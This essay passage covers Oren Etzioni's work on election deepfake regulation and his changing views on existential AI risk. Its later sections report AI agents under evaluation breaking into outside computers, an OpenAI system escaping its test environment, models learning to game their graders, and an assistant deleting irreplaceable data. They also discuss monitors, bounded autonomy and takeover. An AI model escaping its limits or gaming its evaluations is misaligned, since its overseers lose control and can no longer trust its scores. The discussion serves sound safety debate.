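MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* describes two California laws from 2024 that failed in court. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive election content. Within weeks a federal judge blocked most of it as probably too broad, because it also restricted protected political speech such as satire. Courts later struck it down on First Amendment grounds, along with a similar law in Hawaii. AB 2655 required large platforms to block election deepfakes. Elon Musk's X Corp challenged it, and in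 August 2025 the court ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

AB 2655 went further than Etzioni's proposal by requiring takedowns, which he saw as a First Amendment problem. He wanted labels. The law's defeat therefore doesn't show that a labelling law would fail, but it suggests that states have limited power over platforms and that Congress may have to impose the duties he wanted.

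Critics of the disclaimer laws include Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), who argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that AI is a poor target for a statute. If lawmakers define it narrowly, a liar can produce the same lie with another tool, and if they define it broadly, the law may cover ordinary photo editing. Powers Gardner and Cleland would instead punish narrow kinds of election deception, which would also address cheap fakes that AI laws don't cover.

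In October 2024 Etzioni told GeekWire that the legislative process was "stymied, particularly at the federal level". Seven months later the Take It Down Act, which covers one of the harms on his list, became law. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This is a takedown rule, unlike the labels he preferred. It largely avoids the false-flag problem because the request comes from the person depicted, who knows whether they consented. There is still no equivalent for elections. Axios reported in June 2026 that federal law didn't require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and that Democrats planned to change this if they won back Congress.

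The European Union has come closer to what Etzioni asked for. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had four more months to comply. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test during that grace period, so their results don't show how well the rules work once fully in force. The Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many people who post deepfakes.

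The Digital Services Act, the main European law for platforms, requires the largest ones to reduce risks to elections and public debate. It lists labelling as one way to do so but doesn't directly require it. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses Etzioni's second complaint about watermarks more directly. According to the Washington Post, it requires large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available".

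Etzioni also insisted that laws were useless without enforcement, and that enforcement needed tools to detect fakes. In the 2026 midterms, detection often seems not to have been the obstacle. In a September story for the Associated Press, Goldin describes a 43-second ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park in a conversation that makes them look bad. Small text names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but the ad never mentions AI, although New York law requires it to. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint with the Board of Elections in August.

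People could tell without a detector that Hochul hadn't recorded an ad for her opponent, and they could tell who had paid for it. To stop ads like this one, the state would have to act on complaints before the vote, with penalties large enough to matter to a campaign. Detection matters much more when a recording is anonymous and officials don't know whether it's real.

Only a small share of the AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count carried disclaimers, but it is harder to say how many campaigns broke the law. Some of the ads ran in states that did not require disclaimers, and some used AI in ways too minor for most of these laws to cover.

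### Media literacy and the 2026 consent rule

Although Etzioni worked on detecting deepfakes, he told GeekWire in October 2024 that "the first, second and third defense has to be media literacy", along with "appropriate skepticism". He mainly advised people to pause after an emotional reaction to a post and ask where it came from. He gave the example of the actor Mark Ruffalo, who shared a fake image of Donald Trump with a million followers because it looked realistic to him.

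Etzioni wanted people to check the source of an item, wait for news organisations to verify it, and not forward it in the meantime. These steps don't require any skill at spotting fakes, so they are compatible with his view that people can't recognise deepfakes. TrueMedia.org had published a quiz of political items from social media, and he said people typically failed to tell which were fake.

The advice is least effective against the last-minute fakes that worried Etzioni most, because a voter who pauses may find that no fact-checker has examined them yet. It also depends on millions of people slowing down while using services that, according to Etzioni, profit from their clicks.

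By October 2026, Etzioni had a more specific proposal for campaign ads. He argued in his GeekWire column that an ad that shows a person without their permission should carry a plain-language label or not air. The rule would apply to the Blakeman ad and to Ken Paxton's ad with an AI-generated James Talarico, but not to the California candidate who used a clone of his own voice. It also avoids the false-flag problem, because a campaign knows whether it asked for permission.

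The rule can't rest on consent alone, however, because almost every attack ad shows an opponent who didn't agree to appear, often in real footage. A workable version would have to single out AI-generated likenesses, which brings back the problem of definition that Powers Gardner and Cleland describe. The rule would also cover satire. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operates a robotic machine that picks his successor. Few viewers would mistake the ad for real footage, but it would need a label because Newsom presumably didn't agree to it.

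"Or not air" is tougher than Etzioni's position in 2024, when he didn't want platforms to remove anything. Applying it to broadcast television would probably require changing federal law, which bars stations from censoring candidates' own ads.

The rule would also miss fakes that don't show a recognisable person. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary, to support claims of fraud. They write that election officials now worry more about fake evidence of this kind than about fake candidate ads.

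## His scepticism about existential risk and how it fits with the deepfake campaign

TrueMedia.org dealt with people who use AI to deceive others. For most of the previous decade, Etzioni had been known for arguing that the public worried far too much about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others feared that such a system might wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future, which researchers call existential risk. Etzioni accepted that this could happen one day but thought it too distant to plan for.

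### Intelligence without autonomy

In December 2014, Etzioni published an essay answering warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He wrote that the popular dystopian picture of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy", a passage quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. He compared an AI that pursued its own purposes to a calculator that started making its own calculations.

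He developed the idea in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017). He said that teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go, was the reverse, because it could choose its next move but couldn't decide to play a different game. Computer viruses aren't intelligent, but they are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine. He concluded that people should worry about autonomous weapons more than intelligent ones.

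The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than Etzioni suggested. In *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a LessWrong forum thread about the essay, one commenter imagined someone carelessly telling a powerful problem-solver to make the trains run on time, and the system treating people as an obstacle. Another wrote that an AI could do damage by pursuing the goals we give it, without inventing its own. Commenters also argued that a tool becomes an agent as soon as a programmer runs it in a loop where it acts, observes the result and acts again. Developers now build AI agents roughly this way.

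Etzioni's own lecture included a small example of the same problem. He imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, and the assistant deleting a data set that took years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal. The assistant has no will of its own and has done exactly what he asked. In 2017 he used the story to show that machines lacked common sense, and he also called for an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system.

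### The 2016 survey

Etzioni's second argument was about when superintelligence might arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about superintelligence in a 2014 book, drawing partly on surveys of AI researchers, and Etzioni ran his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the field's main American professional society sent it to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, and 80 replied. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked only, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

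| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and, according to BioEdge, reported that 92% of respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review published his article as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

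Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the danger, had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years". They wrote that, by the same logic, we should ignore catastrophic climate change because it is decades away. They added that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

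They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which did cover harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. That figure combines the answers "on balance bad" and "existential catastrophe", so it doesn't show how many feared extinction.

Russell and Dafoe were right about the survey. It measured when researchers expected superintelligence, and we can't infer much about the danger from a date unless we also know how long it would take to prepare. In his published response, Etzioni said that risk claims should rest on data and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he didn't answer their objection. In an interview that year, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he agreed that AI could "absolutely" spell doom for humanity on a thousand-year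 horizon, but he didn't want that possibility to distract people from jobs and weapons.

### Canaries in the coal mine

By 2020 Etzioni had a better answer to when to prepare. In "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", also for MIT Technology Review, he proposed watching for "canaries", new abilities that would give early warning of human-level AI. He named AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars and AI doctors, and suggested a limited conversation test as a fourth. Amazon's Alexa had failed to help when he told it that his trophy wouldn't fit in his carry-on "because it is too large", and he thought a machine that couldn't work out what "it" meant was not about to take over the world.

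Etzioni's conversation canary has clearly fallen. He said it would fall if Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", and by 2023 he was recommending ChatGPT and similar tools to audiences as entertaining and useful.

It is less clear whether self-driving cars have passed Etzioni's test. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities and, according to the company's own safety analyses, are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Etzioni had said that the canary would fall only when cars reached human-level driving, and had warned about failures in unusual situations. The cars may have met his standard for average safety, but averages don't show how well they handle those situations.

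The AI doctor he described would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. In 2025, Google researchers reported in Nature that in text-chat consultations with actors playing patients, their system AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than primary care doctors did. The consultations included the interview, which he had singled out as harder than reading scans, but not physical examinations or responsibility for a patient over time. His warning sign has therefore been only partly met.

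AI that formulates its own learning problems is the hardest of Etzioni's warning signs to judge. He meant a system that could decide what it needed to learn, collect the data and use the feedback, as a person does when learning to drive. AI now does part of this work in developing its successors, by writing code and helping to run experiments. People still choose the goals, but AI looks closer to meeting this description than it did in 2020, when Etzioni wrote that machines couldn't "even remotely" replicate any of these abilities.

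His reassurance depended on his claim that, once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. He gave no estimate of how long either would take. A LessWrong post, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, objected that his canaries were a poor choice because an AI that could do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human-level, so its arrival would leave little time. The post, written as COVID-19 was spreading, compared his advice to cutting funds for disease control until a local outbreak appears.

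Etzioni also rejected the view that a catastrophe as large as extinction deserves preparation however unlikely it is. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that an infinite punishment makes it rational to act as if God exists. He noted that an equally improbable god might punish Christians, so the same reasoning can support opposite conclusions. That is a good objection to arguments from tiny probabilities, but the *Response* pointed out that people buckle their seat belts against risks much smaller than the chance of human-level AI arriving soon. The disagreement is therefore partly about how probable the danger is, and three or four sick canaries should raise anyone's estimate of that probability, including Etzioni's.

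Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) took up the idea more systematically in *Artificial Canaries*. They proposed a method for identifying early warning signs and applied it both to progress towards human-level AI and to uses of AI that could undermine democracy. Etzioni soon began to worry about AI's threat to democracy.

### What he said in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the most advanced AI. Etzioni told a conference that year that a pause would only give foreign competitors a lead or help Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, catch up (Technology Policy Institute, *AI*, 2023). He thought the letter was vague and mainly expressed a feeling that things were moving too fast.

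He also repeated his 2014 argument almost unchanged. He said that fears of an AI takeover assumed "a being with its own will", whereas generative AI was a tool with "very, very limited autonomy, if any". He warned against assuming that rapid progress would continue. But he disagreed with speakers who saw nothing new in the technology, and said it created "a new set of threats".

He was still sceptical about superintelligence while running TrueMedia.org. In a 2024 Turing Post interview, *How TrueMedia Fights the Battle Against Fake News*, he said AI was "still very far from human-level intelligence". In the same interview, he called the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire "a canary in the coal mine" because he expected many more political deepfakes to follow.

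### Consistency or a change of mind

The deepfake campaign can be read as a continuation of his earlier views. AI needs no autonomy to forge a recording, and it needs very little intelligence compared with the systems discussed in the existential-risk debate. Someone decides to deceive voters and uses AI to do it. In the 2017 lecture, Etzioni had called AI "a fancy pencil" that people could use to draw beautiful or horrific pictures. He had also proposed that AI systems be required to disclose that they are AI, and mentioned bots that posed as people in the 2016 election. His 2019 proposal to sign digital media came from the same concern.

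There is also evidence that Etzioni's outlook changed during 2023. He went to that year's meeting with President Biden as an optimist, but by the end of the year he was "completely terrified" about the election. He told the Technology Policy Institute that he used his three minutes with Biden to recommend AI for people with disabilities and easier immigration for skilled AI workers. He didn't mention forgeries, although seven months later he was leading an organisation that worked only on them.

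Etzioni came to see the misuse of AI as more urgent, but his opinion of superintelligence stayed the same through 2024, so the campaign wasn't a conversion to the views of Bostrom or Russell. He wanted clear warning signs before anyone diverted effort to superintelligence, yet he started work on deepfakes because of a forecast that he admitted he couldn't prove. He could reply that warning signs for deepfakes had already appeared, since a fake recording had circulated before Slovakia's election in September 2023. But the warnings of a "tsunami" went well beyond that evidence, and he thought it right to prepare anyway, which is the same case that people who worry about existential risk make for starting early.

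### Whether one danger distracts from the other

Etzioni wrote in 2020 that "AI eschatology" without early warning signs was a distraction from existing problems such as discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. The same complaint became common in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

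In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie replied that attention to a rogue superintelligence could draw regulators, researchers and the public away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. This is close to Etzioni's view, though he talked more about the people who misuse the technology.

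Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in a report carried by Cheddar that society could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while also starting to address potential catastrophes. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who called for care before anyone had built a bomb.

The best evidence on this favours Hendrycks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants, in which people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, so they don't rule out competition for legislators' time or foundations' budgets, which are limited. But much of the work overlaps. For example, a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents could help with both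 kinds of danger.

### Murphy's Law of AI

In August 2026 Etzioni wrote in GeekWire about what he called "Murphy's Law of AI": anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong. He was responding to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute that AI systems under evaluation had broken into outside organisations' computers or tried to. He wrote that none of this required superintelligence, only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard".

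He traced the law to his 2018 article, and the hard-drive story from the year before makes the same point. The agents were pursuing goals that people had given them, so his 2014 claim that AI wouldn't act for its own purposes is technically still true. But it is no longer very reassuring, because an agent that finds its own route to a goal has much more autonomy than a calculator. The danger he now described is the one that the LessWrong commenters had raised against him in 2014.

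Many AI companies rely on alignment, which means training a system so that its goals and behaviour match what people intend. Etzioni thinks alignment can't be trusted because perfect alignment is impossible, nobody has settled whose values the system should follow, and it doesn't help when someone removes the safety training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a goal of an AI that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its written principles. Etzioni replied that "almost never" isn't a safety property, because agents perform so many tasks. If they carry out 5 million tasks a day and 0.1% go wrong, there would be 5,000 violations every day. At 99.99% reliability there would still be 500.

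His alternative is bounded autonomy, which restricts what an agent can access rather than trying to control its goals. People set the limits in advance, and software outside the model enforces them. He compares this to an electrical circuit breaker, which cuts the power whatever caused the surge. An agent that shouldn't use the internet would have no connection, rather than an instruction not to use it. In 2016, he first raised the related idea of "AI Guardians", AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A circuit breaker is simpler than a guardian because it doesn't have to interpret what it stops.

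The arithmetic he uses against alignment applies to boundaries too. If a boundary stops 99% of 5,000 attempted violations a day, 50 get through. If worse-aligned agents attempted a violation in a tenth of their tasks, there would be 500,000 attempts a day, and 5,000 would get through the same boundary. Etzioni is right that alignment alone isn't enough, but the example also shows why giving up on it would be a mistake. Both calculations assume that failures happen at random, whereas a capable agent may look for the weak point and use it repeatedly.

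Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, has made a similar objection. He said in a 2019 Guardian article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?*, that an AI much smarter than its makers might understand its constraints better than they do. He compared its position to waking up in a prison built by "blind five-year-olds". Etzioni answers objections of this kind by saying that, in their extreme form, they assume AI is omnipotent, and "AI is not God". But to escape, an AI only needs to find one gap that its builders missed, and Etzioni's own column describes systems far short of superintelligence that found such gaps.

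Bounded autonomy also does little about deepfakes. Etzioni criticises alignment for failing against people who run openly available models with no safeguards, but a forger who runs such a model on a home computer also sets its boundaries. Bounded autonomy addresses agents that go wrong when the person using them wants them to stay within limits.

### The debate with Tegmark and the case for a higher risk

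In October 2026, Etzioni wrote about his debate with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who, according to The Guardian (2023), had organised the pause letter. Years earlier the two had appeared together on Seattle radio, and KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?* presented both as optimists. In the new debate they agreed that corporate self-regulation wouldn't work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error.

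Both descriptions can be true, since people can leave a gap in a boundary and an AI can go through it in pursuit of a high score. But the remedy depends on which was the main problem. Better engineering could prevent the next failure if the main fault was human, but if it was the system's own behaviour, stronger boundaries may only delay another failure while the systems become more capable.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, takes the more alarming view. In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and by November 2026 he considered the risk high. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who signed the extinction statement, has warned publicly since 2023 that superintelligence may be closer than he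 once thought and that nobody knows how to control it.

Christiano's diagnosis is very close to Etzioni's "scoreboard", but Etzioni treats the problem as a matter for ordinary safety engineering, while Christiano thinks it could end with AI in control. A system that has learned to look good to its graders might behave well in every test, which could lead people to relax its limits.

Economic pressure could also weaken the limits. An agent that books travel needs little access, but one that runs a company's computer systems or helps train the next generation of AI needs a great deal. "Only the access they need" therefore becomes a looser limit as people hand over more work. Etzioni acknowledges that boundaries have drawbacks, and notes that the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access because it couldn't otherwise measure what they could do. Companies competing to sell the most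 capable agents will have similar reasons to give their agents more access, and he and Tegmark agree that these companies can't be left to regulate themselves.
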